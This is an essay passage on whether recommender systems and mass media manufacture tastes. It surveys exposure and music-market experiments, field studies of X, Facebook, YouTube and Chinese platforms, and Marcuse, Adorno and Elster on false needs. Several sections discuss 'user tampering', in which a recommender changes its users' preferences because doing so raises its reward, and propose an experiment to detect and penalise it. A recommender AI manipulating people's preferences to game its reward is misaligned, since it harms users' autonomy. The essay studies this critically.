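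These figures show how few songs got a chance, but not what listeners thought of them. In a footnote, MacDougald proposed playing six songs, without naming their writers or publishers, to five performers and five ordinary listeners. Three would be songs that big publishers were about to promote, and three would come from small firms that could not afford to promote theirs. He expected the panels to find no great difference in quality. He only proposed this test, and with six songs and ten judges, a failure to find a difference would have proved little. He also concluded that plugging standardises listeners' tastes and gradually eradicates them, but he based this on an assumption, writing that "it may be assumed".

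He also found the case of the guitarist Charlie Christian especially convincing. Christian was unknown until he joined Benny Goodman's heavily promoted band in the summer of 1939, and six months later he won a magazine's poll for best guitarist by 2,665 votes to 1,877. But Christian is now among the most admired guitarists in jazz history, so the promotion may have helped only by letting voters hear him.

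*Making a Hit* (1941), a shorter version of the same study by Columbia University's Office of Radio Research, reported that a song had practically no chance without plugging and that plugged songs occasionally failed. Sheet-music sales usually followed radio play by about two weeks, which suggests that airplay led to sales, but sales also affected airplay. Publishers dropped any song that wasn't selling after a "drive week" of intense promotion, so the songs that stayed on the air longest were partly those that people had already begun to buy.

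A dispute over fees soon provided something closer to an experiment. For the first ten months of 1941, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), which represented most established songwriters, withheld its music from the three major networks. The broadcasters filled the gap with songs from a rival organisation they had set up. John Gray Peatman described the result in *Radio Research 1942-1943* (Lazarsfeld and Stanton, 1944). He had sales figures for 20 of the year's hits, which sold between 120,000 and 461,000 copies each, and none came from an ASCAP publisher.

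This is good evidence that a song needed radio to sell, but poor evidence that repetition creates liking, because people are unlikely to buy a song they have never heard, even if they would have liked it. If MacDougald was right that no more than 20 songs sold 100,000 copies in a normal year, the public bought about as many hits as usual from a substitute catalogue, some of which came from firms that had not existed a year earlier. This fits Adorno's view that one hit could replace another, but it would also have happened if there were plenty of good songwriters outside ASCAP.

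Peatman thought people exaggerated the extent of plugging. On the New York stations he studied, every 137 evening performances included 100 different songs. This is compatible with MacDougald's figures, because a song that a station plays once an evening for three months still gets about 90 performances.

### Repetition in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested repetition more directly by studying the mere exposure effect, in which people like something better simply because they have met it before. In *Affective consequences in adults and children of repeated exposure to auditory stimuli*, Heingartner and Hall (1974) played 30-second excerpts of Pakistani music to 96 American college students, and then to 54 fourth-grade children. Both groups gave higher liking ratings to the excerpts they had heard more often, up to the maximum of eight hearings, even though no announcer or chart told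 them that the music was good.

But the music was new to the students, so they may have been discovering it. Ruling that out requires music with less to discover.

*The Effects of Repeated Exposure on Liking and Judgments of Musical Unity* (2006) comes close to testing whether exposure creates liking. The researchers played 74 people short classical piano pieces, some intact and some stitched together from three unrelated works. At first, people liked the intact pieces better and heard more unity in them. Over four hearings, their liking for the patchworks rose and their liking for the intact pieces fell. They also came to hear more unity in the patchworks.

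This result is hard to reconcile with a simple discovery account. It fits Adorno's claim that listeners mistake their own familiarity with a song for a quality of the song. But it counts against his belief that repeated listening rewards a well-made whole but not a string of replaceable parts, because liking rose for the patchworks and fell for the real compositions. A defender of the discovery account could reply that listeners were learning to expect the joins, or that each fragment was worth hearing by itself. Listeners also heard each piece only four times, far less often than a plugged song was played in a month.

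The benefit of repetition also depends on how closely people listen. *Liking and memory for musical stimuli as a function of exposure* (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004) reports three experiments in which some people had to concentrate on the music and others heard it only incidentally. Incidental listeners liked a piece more the more often they had heard it, especially when it was closer to real music. Among people who concentrated, liking for the most realistic music rose at first and then fell. In a later commentary, *The role of exposure in emotional responses to music* (2008), Schellenberg wrote that people generally like music they have heard before, unless they have heard it too often.

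These results partly support Adorno's 1938 essay, which described the typical listener to hits as inattentive, since inattentive listeners' liking kept rising. They give less support to his idea that hits go stale because listeners take revenge on them. Attentive listeners' liking fell in a laboratory, where no publisher was trying to sell them anything, so boredom seems enough to explain the decline.

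Krueger and colleagues' simulated readers never tire of a topic. Judging by these experiments, that may be a fair approximation for music playing while someone works, but it is a poor one for anything people attend to closely. A long-horizon recommender trained on real listeners might therefore learn to space out its repetitions.

All these experiments measured how much people liked the particular pieces they had heard. The listener who started looking for more slow electronic music had acquired a taste for a whole style, which is a larger change. Higher ratings for a few familiar excerpts don't show that repetition can produce a taste for a style.

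### Songs that are popular because they are popular

Besides repetition, plugging involved what MacDougald called the "build-up", in which radio hosts told listeners that a song was, or was about to be, a great success. In August 1939 the bandleader Bob Crosby told radio listeners that they would all sing, dance and whistle "Day In – Day Out" into another winner. By late October it was number one on the *Hit Parade*. We can't know whether the song would have done as well without Crosby's announcement, but in the 2000s three sociologists built a music market that they could run several times.

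Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), recruited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to, rate and download songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Each world's counts started from zero. Because the worlds had the same songs and comparable audiences, their download rankings should have been similar if a song's appeal determined its success.

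Seeing other people's choices widened the gap between hits and flops and made the hits harder to predict. Both effects grew when the researchers made the counts more prominent. In the *New York Times Magazine* in 2007, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which came 26th out of 48 among people who chose independently, first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. But Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs, judged by the independent group's choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, while almost any result was possible for the rest.

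Salganik and Watts then tested whether false information about songs' popularity could become true. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants, they inverted the chart so that new visitors saw the least popular song at the top with the most downloads. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, and people who saw the inverted chart downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because many of them tried the songs at the top and did not think them worth keeping.

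The news site Mic covered this experiment under the headline *Here's How Pop Music Brainwashes You Into Liking Truly Terrible Songs*, but the main results concern downloads. A chart can change which songs people download without changing how much they like them, because people are more likely to listen to songs near the top. Suppose half the people who try either of two songs download it. If 60 people try the song at the top and 10 try the one at the bottom, the first gets 30 downloads and the second gets 5, although people like them equally.

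Lynn, Walker and Peterson (2016), in *Is Popular More Likeable?*, examined liking separately in an experimental music market. They found that popularity made people rate a song as more likeable only if the song was of lower quality. This helps explain how a weak song can overtake a better one, but not why some good songs become enormous hits. The result is more useful for Adorno, who mostly complained about weak songs, but neither he nor MacDougald would have expected the better songs to get no such boost.

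These music-market experiments tested the build-up rather than repetition, since participants did not hear the same song day after day. The build-up strongly affected which songs people chose, but had a much weaker effect on how much they liked them. It also didn't require an industry, since no publisher was promoting anything in the 2006 experiment and the charts diverged because visitors followed one another. A song can therefore become a hit largely by accident, without being plugged or being much better than its rivals.

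### When a displayed rating changes the viewer's own

Some recommenders show users a predicted rating, such as four stars out of five, before they watch or listen. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on whether this number affects the rating people give afterwards. In the first two, people saw a system's rating for a television programme, watched it and rated it straight away. Their ratings moved towards the number they had seen. The third experiment distorted the displayed ratings by different amounts for the same person, and the effect grew in proportion to the distortion.

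In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that each star the experimenters added to or subtracted from a prediction moved people's own ratings in the same direction by about 0.35 stars on average. The effect appeared for films, television, songs and jokes. When people could name their own price for a song, up to 99 cents, an extra star in the prediction raised what they were willing to pay by almost 20 percent, even though they had to sample the song first.

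The distortion makes the system that causes it look more accurate. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme three stars, but the service predicts four. She now gives it 3.35, and the service records an error of 0.65 stars instead of 1. This is a small version of Horkheimer and Adorno's circle, because the service's predictions influence the ratings used to evaluate them. But an effect of 0.35 can't sustain a false taste by itself. If the service then predicts 3.35 for a similar programme, she gives that one about 3.12, and after a few more rounds the predictions settle near her own view.

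It is also unclear whether viewers' liking changed at all. The effect varied with how reliable they thought the system was, so they were not merely repeating the last number they had seen. They may have treated the prediction as information about how good the programme was, in which case it changed their beliefs rather than their taste. An experimenter could check by telling viewers afterwards that the number was random and asking them to rate the programme again. Adomavicius and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied whether the effect lasts even a day.

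Adomavicius and colleagues found no discernible effect on people's own ratings when they saw a list of items the system had picked for them, without predicted ratings. The effect in these experiments came from the displayed number, which limits how far the results apply to most feeds, since a service that simply plays the next song doesn't display one.

### Adorno and the royal wedding

Adorno eventually had some survey evidence of his own. In his 1969 essay "Free Time", he describes a study by the Frankfurt institute of how Germans reacted to the wedding of Princess Beatrix of the Netherlands and Claus von Amsberg, a German diplomat. Broadcasters and illustrated weeklies had covered the wedding incessantly. The researchers expected the public to take it as seriously as the media did, and to overrate the importance of famous individuals compared with social forces.

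Many people did enjoy the wedding as a unique occasion. But when the interviewers also asked about its political significance, many of the same people gave sober and critical answers. Adorno calls this "split consciousness" and says the institute's expectations had been too simple. He presents the study as a textbook case of how empirical research can correct critical theory.

The survey is thin evidence. Adorno had only looked over the material briefly, because the institute had put off the full analysis, and he declines to say what proportion of people gave the critical answers. He also doesn't report any comparison with people who had missed the coverage. The survey measured something different from the other studies in this section, namely what people enjoyed and what they thought important. Someone can consider a wedding trivial and still want to watch it, and the answers don't show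 whether the coverage had created that wish.

Adorno had long known that consumers could see through what they consumed, but in "Free Time" he drew a more hopeful conclusion. He argued that people accept the industry's products "with a kind of reservation" and that their real interests are still strong enough to resist, within limits. He saw in this a chance for them to grow into independence. He was already moving in this direction a few years earlier in "Transparencies on Film", where he argued that critics who study only production can't assume that films match what audiences want. For example, he suggested that films condemning loose living had taught young couples to kiss in the street.

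Adorno gave up the idea that the industry controls its audience completely, which was the least defensible part of the thesis, but he kept a milder form of the claim about demand. In "Free Time" he uses the example of camping, writing that the industry could not have sold people all those tents and camper vans if they had not already longed to get away from home. Business extended that longing and sold it back to them, he argues, so that "what they want is forced upon them once again". This is close to what the experiments support, since they show that repetition and popularity add to people's liking for particular things, within limits. But Adorno does not estimate how much of the campers' enthusiasm existed before the industry began selling to them.

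## Evidence from recommenders in use

Laboratory experiments show that a few hearings can make people like a piece of music more, but a feed can influence the same person every day for years. Experiments on real feeds address three questions: whether feeds change their users, whether the change lasts once the feed is gone, and whether the recommender made the change because it raised its own reward. Only a change made for that reason would be user tampering, since a feed can also change people as a side effect.

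Most of these experiments measure political opinions. Evans and Kasirzadeh include opinions among the things a recommender might change, but a person's view of a war isn't a want that the platform then satisfies. Her choices of which accounts to follow and which videos to watch are closer to that kind of want.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 the social media platform X let its users choose between two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The other used an algorithm to reorder those posts and add posts from accounts they did not follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment without the company's help. They randomly assigned active users in the United States to one of the feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the study.

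About three quarters of them had already been using the algorithmic feed. For these people the experiment tested the effect of switching the algorithm off, and for the rest it tested the effect of switching it on. The table compares people who switched with similar people who stayed where they were, in percentage points:

| Outcome after seven weeks | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
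| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The estimate for switching off was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero and precise enough to rule out an effect equal and opposite to that of switching on. Neither switch affected which party people identified with, or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other one.

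This is good evidence that X's feed changed some people's opinions in 2023, although the estimates for switching the algorithm on come from only about 1,200 users. The effect seems to have been concentrated among Republicans and independents. The algorithm also raised the share of conservative posts in the feed from about 15 to 17 percent and reduced the share of posts from news organisations from 27 to 11 percent.

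### A changed person or a changed feed

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lack of any effect from turning the algorithm off to the accounts people follow. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists, and people who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it introduced them to. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of users who had moved to the algorithmic feed would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched.

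If this is right, the lasting change may be as much in the user's surroundings as in her preferences. Suppose a music listener subscribes to a dozen electronic labels that her streaming service suggested, then turns off recommendations. She will still receive every new release from those labels. Her choice to subscribe is some evidence of what she wanted, but she made it only once and it stays in force until she reverses it. Her taste might drift back if somebody restored her old subscriptions. Researchers could restore the old follow lists of some X users and see whether their opinions returned to what they had been. Gauthier and colleagues did not try this.

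Gauthier and colleagues infer that the effect lasts by looking at a different group, people who were already on the algorithmic feed when the study began. They did not switch anyone onto that feed and then off again. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a college education and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to it.

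The experiment also can't show why the algorithm favoured certain posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, so the algorithm may have promoted activists simply because people respond to them immediately. Elon Musk's preferences may also matter, although an earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company.

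### Switching off a familiar feed

The best-known evidence that feeds don't change political attitudes comes from Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. They recruited them in August 2020 through invitations at the top of their feeds, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

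This matches what happened when X users switched the algorithm off. The same result would also have occurred if the feeds had never changed people, had changed them permanently, or had left them in changed surroundings. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents, raised the last possibility in an interview that Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. She argued that by the autumn of 2020, thousands of users had already joined enormous groups whose posts would flood a chronological feed. She added that Meta had some of its most aggressive election protections in place at the time.

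An experiment in India avoids the problem of followed accounts. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, studied a platform similar to TikTok, which the paper calls TipTop, where users seldom follow one another. From February to December 2023, 2 million users received randomly chosen posts instead of personalised ones, while 6 million others kept the usual algorithm. Over a month, the users shown random posts spent 35 percent less time on the platform. They viewed 27 percent fewer toxic (abusive or threatening) posts but shared only 20 percent fewer, and were 18 percent more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. A survey of more than 8,000 users afterwards found no difference in political attitudes and was large enough to rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points.

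Kalra concludes that users' tastes are largely fixed. Those tastes did persist when the feed changed, and the accounts users followed can't explain why. But TipTop had been choosing posts for these users before the experiment began, so nobody knows how far it had already shaped the tastes it was matching. The Netflix estimates have the same problem. Kalra's statistical model doesn't settle the question, because it assumes that tastes are fixed.

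Among users who had previously been least exposed to toxic content, random selection raised the number of toxic posts they viewed in a month from about 10 to 13, but they did not share more of them. This counts against the idea that exposure readily creates a taste for such posts, although three extra posts a month is very little exposure compared with two broadcasts a day of a plugged song.

### Changing what the feed contains

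Researchers can also test a feed's influence by changing its contents directly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,256 X users over ten days of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their software reranked posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy, which changed how users felt about the other party.

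Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. For six months a browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings, such as ones that promoted posts showing compassion or reasoning, or added reliable news. On average the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, and with the long-run American trend, a widening of about 0.6 degrees a year. On their broader index of polarisation the change was only 0.03 standard deviations. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X.

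Feeds can therefore change how people feel, though not by much. Stray and colleagues took their last measurements while the new rankings were still running, so the results don't show whether the change would have lasted once the rankings stopped. They also compared one ranking with another, so the results don't show how people would feel with no ranking at all.

Changing what people watch on YouTube is easier than changing what they think. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of the site and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people, using real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched up to five videos and chose each new one from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side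 as the video they had just watched, and for others, two did.

With the slanted recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But even random choices would have shifted by about 12 points, because the recommendations contained more videos from one side, so the change in viewing isn't evidence of a change in taste. Opinions hardly moved, and the clearest exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The videos could persuade to some extent, since moderates' opinions depended on whether their first video was liberal or conservative. But sessions averaged only 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing.

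### When the system remembers and the user does not

A lasting change in behaviour can also come from the recommender's own records. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) studied 2,142 frequent YouTube users for a month in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. For two weeks, a browser extension played news videos on some users' computers in a tab they could not see. YouTube responded by recommending more news to them, and they watched more of it. Some of the effects continued after the videos stopped. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of news, which made no difference to what they watched.

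YouTube had learned from videos that the users never watched, so their tastes could not have started the change, although some of them may have acquired a taste for news once it began to appear. Yu and colleagues detected no change in the users' political attitudes.

A campaign urging people to go to bed increased their late-night use of a video platform. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record brief clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, it ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign raised late-night use by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent. Eight weeks after it ended, late-night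 use was still 3.6 percent higher.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity-related content to discover that they liked it. The clips supplied the missing data, the platform updated its estimates of those users' preferences, and their feeds changed accordingly. To test this explanation, they split the number of videos that people played in each category into two factors:

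$$\text{played} = \text{recommended} \times \frac{\text{played}}{\text{recommended}}$$

The first factor on the right is the platform's choice and the second is the user's response. Recommendations increased most in categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content in users' feeds before the campaign, as the explanation predicts. Users' response also rose in almost every category, but didn't follow that pattern. Luo and colleagues attribute this rise to a better choice of videos within each category. They also found no effect on live broadcasts, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, so users had probably not just grown fonder of the platform.

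Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.58 percent over the following eight weeks, compared with 3.89 percent for games. People awake at 2 a.m. may watch more games, in which case a new habit of staying up late could have changed the mix of videos. The effect is also remarkably large. The campaign raised the share of users who received a clip by only 16 percentage points, so a single clip must have greatly increased late-night viewing among those it reached.

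If Luo and colleagues are right, the platform found a taste it had been neglecting, and users' tastes need not have changed. An analyst who saw only eight weeks of higher engagement could easily have concluded that the campaign had changed people. To find out whether a change has lasted in the user, researchers need to observe her on a feed that uses neither her record nor the accounts she follows.

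### Whether Amazon made tastes harder to change

A recommender might also keep people's tastes where they are, which is closer to Adorno's 1963 complaint. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) looked for signs of this in Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. He used Barrier-to-Exit, which Bogdana Rakova and Rumman Chowdhury proposed in 2019 as a measure of how much effort a user must make to show a recommender that her preferences have changed.

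The measure starts with a score for a reader's interest in a category, such as thrillers, in each period $t$. It then adds up her scores during the time it takes her to go from unusually high interest to unusually low interest:

$$c_t = \sum_j m_{tj}\, r_{tj}, \qquad B = \sum_{t_x < \tau < t_y} c_\tau$$

Here $r_{tj}$ is her rating of book $j$, from 1 to 5, and $m_{tj}$ is how well the book fits the category, from 0 to 1. Her interest is in its usual range when it is within two standard deviations of her recent average. It is above that range at $t_x$ and below it at $t_y$. If she has three scores of 4 in between, her barrier is 12, and with five, it is 20.

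After adjusting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8 percent a year, or about 43 percent over two decades. But the formula doesn't include recommendations. Amazon's range of books and its customers' reviewing habits also changed over those years, and either change could have affected the scores. Ratings are also a poor record of what the recommender learned, because Amazon can use purchases and browsing, and customers write reviews largely for one another.

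The sample is a more serious problem. The measure exists only for people who rated many books and whose interest in some category fell from high to low. That left about 50,000 unusually active reviewers, roughly a third of 1 percent of the 15 million people in the data, although Rystrøm gives the share as 0.1 percent. The selection also excludes anyone whose tastes never changed, so the study would have missed any readers whose tastes Amazon had held completely fixed. Rystrøm accepts that he has no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

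### How far ahead recommenders in use look

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues described long-horizon training, which makes user tampering more likely, as a growing trend. More recent papers suggest that such training is still far from standard. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that widely used ranking models are still optimized mainly for clicks and other immediate actions. It adds that long-term user retention remains a difficult target even for the newest systems, which use one very large model for most of the ranking.

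The platforms in the field experiments fit this description. The Chinese video platform ranks each video by a weighted mix of predicted viewing time, likes, shares and other actions. TipTop ranks posts by how well they match a user's past engagement. Neither method directly raises a recommendation's score for making the user more responsive next month.

Cost is one reason companies have been slow to adopt reinforcement learning. *RecoMind* (2025) describes moving an existing system to it as expensive and risky. Its method starts from the model already in use and, for safety, keeps the new policy close to that model. This should also make it harder for training to find an elaborate strategy for changing users' preferences. The method is meant to improve a single session, meaning one continuous period of use.

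*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses the same horizon. It trains a recommender on the discounted reward from a whole session, using REINFORCE, the method from Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma test. The trained recommender was slightly worse than conventional models at retrieving the items people had chosen, but better on estimates of long-term value, which depend partly on a model of how users respond.

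A session can be long enough for tampering in principle. Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulated recommender needed only 30 recommendations, and a typical user of the Chinese platform gets through that many in about eight minutes. But real people would have to change as quickly as the simulated users, and in the YouTube experiments participants' opinions barely moved in 23 minutes. A recommender that optimizes over one session may therefore gain little from tampering with political opinions, though moods and cravings could change faster.

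*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes work at Spotify to improve people's listening over months. The engineers began with a reinforcement learning model and simplified it by assuming that recommendations satisfy users in the long run largely by forming "item-level listening habits", such as returning regularly to a particular show. In repeated randomised tests, this approach increased engagement with the app.

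This is the closest of these systems to a recommender that gains by changing its users. Its designers deliberately gave it credit for habits that its recommendations help to form. The system would presumably make different recommendations if they formed no habits, which would meet Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition of exploited user tampering. But the tests measured only engagement, and a listener who returns to a podcast every week may just have discovered one that suits her.

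Myopic training doesn't rule out tampering either. Companies often test two versions of a recommender on users for weeks and keep the one that performs better. This resembles population-based training, in which selection among myopic learners revealed an incentive that their own training had hidden. If one version makes people keener on what the service offers, it could win such a test even if no engineer intended that effect. Companies compare far fewer versions than Krueger and colleagues did in their simulations, so the selection pressure towards tampering is probably weaker.

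### An experiment to find out whether changing users paid

None of these experiments can show that a recommender changed its users because doing so raised its reward. Comparing a long-horizon learner with a myopic one isn't enough, because looking ahead has other advantages. For example, to learn more about a listener's taste, a music service might play her slow electronic tracks that she will probably skip. This could increase its reward later even if her taste never changes.

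A streaming company could distinguish between the two explanations. It would first train a long-horizon learner and look for a choice that lowers its immediate reward, such as playing a week of slow electronic tracks to people who usually skip them. It would then randomly assign new listeners of that kind to hear either the week of electronic tracks or whatever a myopic learner chose.

For the next few months, both groups would hear the same playlists, which the learner had put together for other people after their own week of electronic tracks. The service therefore could not use what it had learned about either group in the first week. If the first group still finished more tracks, the listeners themselves must have changed. The size of the difference would depend on the baseline, which is what the other group heard in the first week.

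Finally, the company would deduct this gain from the learner's reward and train it again. Suppose each listener finishes 3 fewer tracks during the electronic week and normally finishes 5 more in the months that follow. If 4 of those 5 come from changes in the listeners, only 1 remains after the deduction. That is less than the 3 lost, so a capable learner should stop playing the electronic week, which had raised its reward by changing the listeners. If only 1 of the 5 comes from changes in the listeners, 4 remain, and the learner should continue, because what it learns about their tastes adds more finished tracks than the week takes away.

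This approximates the comparison in Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition. The company would need large groups because the effects are likely to be small, and it would have to count people who cancel their subscriptions as having finished nothing. Outside researchers can reorder a feed with a browser extension, but they can't retrain the recommender behind it, so they would need the company's cooperation.

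## How to tell whether a changed preference is a bad one

Suppose the streaming company ran that experiment and found that four of the five extra finished tracks came from changes in its listeners. It would know that it had manufactured a preference and that this had led listeners to finish more tracks, but not whether it had harmed anyone. The listener enjoys slow electronic music in June, and teachers and friends change people's tastes all the time without anyone objecting. To call the change bad, someone has to say what she would otherwise have wanted and whose judgement of the two outcomes counts. Critical theorists were arguing over both questions in the 1940s, long before machine-learning researchers faced them when writing objectives for recommenders.

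### False needs and who may judge them

Herbert Marcuse, a colleague of Horkheimer's at the Institute, gave the best-known answer in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). He defines false needs as those "superimposed upon the individual by particular social interests in his repression" and says they perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. The definition therefore covers both a need's origin and its effects.

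Evidence that a preference was manufactured isn't evidence of a false need. A public broadcaster that taught its audience to like Schönberg would have manufactured a preference, but not a false need, unless the taste somehow helped to repress the audience. A need can also be false even if the company that satisfies it did nothing to create it. Marcuse counts most of the prevailing needs to relax and have fun among the false ones. If a listener needs slow electronic music to recover from a job that nobody should have to do, Marcuse might call that need false whether or not a music service gave her the taste.

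For Marcuse, a listener's enjoyment of the music doesn't show that her need for it is a true one. He calls the satisfaction of false needs "euphoria in unhappiness", and thinks such a need stays false however completely a person identifies with it. In his view, only vital needs, such as food, clothing and housing, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

Marcuse then argues that no tribunal could justly decide which needs are false. People must answer for themselves, but only "if and when they are free to give their own answer". As long as others manipulate them, their answer is not their own. This leaves nobody who can decide at present, since experts have no right to and the public isn't yet free. He does offer a standard, the best possible development of all individuals with the resources available, beginning with less poverty and toil. That might help a society choose between building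 houses and advertising cars, but it helps little in judging a taste in music.

He also replies to the objection that he overrates the media. He says people were "preconditioned receptacles of long standing" before mass radio and television reached them, so the conditioning didn't start with them. This protects his theory from most experiments on feeds, because people who have never used a feed are conditioned too. But if there was no time before the influence and nobody escaped it, he has no baseline for saying what people would otherwise have wanted.

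### Adorno's doubts about the distinction

Adorno had already abandoned the distinction that Marcuse relied on. In the summer of 1942, the exiled Institute held a seminar on needs in Los Angeles. At a preliminary meeting in June, which Marcuse also attended, Adorno still wanted to understand the difference between "genuine" and "false" needs, according to New Left Review's *introduction to ‘theory of needs’*. Two months later, Adorno (1942) argued in *Theses on Need* that nobody could draw the line in advance.

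Adorno begins with hunger, which looks like the most natural need of all. Some people eat locusts, but a hungry person in Los Angeles wants food that doesn't disgust him, and what disgusts him depends on a long social history. Nobody can separate out a purely natural hunger. The same is surely true of taste in music, so the listener has no natural taste that the service could have left untouched. Hayek later made a similar point about novels to defend the market.

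Adorno also refuses to rank deep needs above shallow ones. He writes that a Beethoven symphony conducted by Toscanini is no better than the next entertainment film. This is hard to reconcile with the view that he merely wanted the public to listen to better music.

But he can't accept people's needs as they are, because he thinks class society produced them. He proposes two ways of criticising needs without sorting them into true and false. The first is to look for needs that defeat themselves. He objects to so-called superficial needs because they aim at a fulfilment that cheats people of that very fulfilment, as when someone tries to escape from work through entertainment that resembles it. This is his most usable idea, because it requires no baseline or judge of tastes, only some knowledge of what the person was hoping for. But it wouldn't condemn the listener's new taste, since she wanted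 to enjoy music and she does.

The second is to satisfy everyone's needs, including those that capitalism produced, and see what happens. Adorno predicts that the needs would change and that people would soon have no use for "the rubbish served to the masses by the cultural monopolies". He thinks it absurd that a revolutionary society would call for Hedy Lamarr's bad acting or Campbell's bad soups. His baseline is what people would want in a classless society, and he admits that even testing the idea would require changing the world radically. His confidence about Hedy Lamarr also conflicts with his argument that nobody can tell which present needs are authentic, since that would leave nobody able to know which ones would survive.

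### The fox and the grapes

Elster raises a similar problem without a theory of capitalism. His essay *Sour grapes*, first published in 1982, takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that some grapes are sour only because he can't reach them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. A utilitarian, who judges an outcome by how well it satisfies people's wants, would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox. Elster asks why satisfying wants should be the measure of justice if the process that shaped the wants had already ruled out the choice.

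A limit on what is available can change people's preferences even if nobody intends the change or profits from it, just as the fox came to dislike the grapes he couldn't reach. Horkheimer and Adorno's studios imposed such a limit by holding supply at the average. Suppose a music service loses its licence for a jazz catalogue, and after a few months one of its users decides that she never cared much for jazz. Her satisfaction hasn't fallen. If people's wants adapted completely, any catalogue would satisfy them equally well, and a company that aimed only at satisfaction would have no reason to prefer one to another.

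Elster distinguishes adaptation from character planning. A Stoic who trains himself to want only what he can have may end up with the same preferences as the fox, but he chose them, whereas the fox's changed without his noticing. The fault lies in how the fox's preference arose, so a critic can object to it without proving that grapes are good.

As a practical check, the service could restore the jazz and tell users that it is back. If her interest returns, her indifference probably depended on the jazz being unavailable. If it doesn't, either she has outgrown jazz or the adaptation has become permanent, and the service can't tell which.

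### The charge of paternalism

Anyone who says that people's wants are not really their own seems to be claiming to know better than they do. This objection applies most strongly to Marcuse, because his theory gives a listener no way to defend her taste. If she says she likes the music, he can reply that her answer isn't her own either. A government that believed this could dismiss every protest as a symptom of manipulation.

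Marcuse and Adorno both saw the danger of letting officials ration culture. Marcuse calls any tribunal on needs reprehensible. Adorno says that worries about whether needs are legitimate arise only when boards and commissions start classifying them and then choose to replace part of the bread ration with Gershwin records. But Marcuse lists false needs himself, so he can reject a tribunal's authority while still claiming the knowledge it would need.

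A better reply is that even if the service refuses to judge the listener's taste, it has to play something, and whatever it plays may affect her taste. At present, the people who influence her taste are those who chose engagement as the target, and they didn't ask her either. This is a good reason to examine the influence, but it doesn't entitle a critic to replace her judgement with his own. Someone can make other music easier for her to find without telling her that she ought to like it.

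### Estimating preferences from past choices

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose that companies should estimate, before deploying a recommender, how it will change its users, and should penalise changes they have no reason to trust. To do this, companies first have to estimate preferences that nobody can observe.

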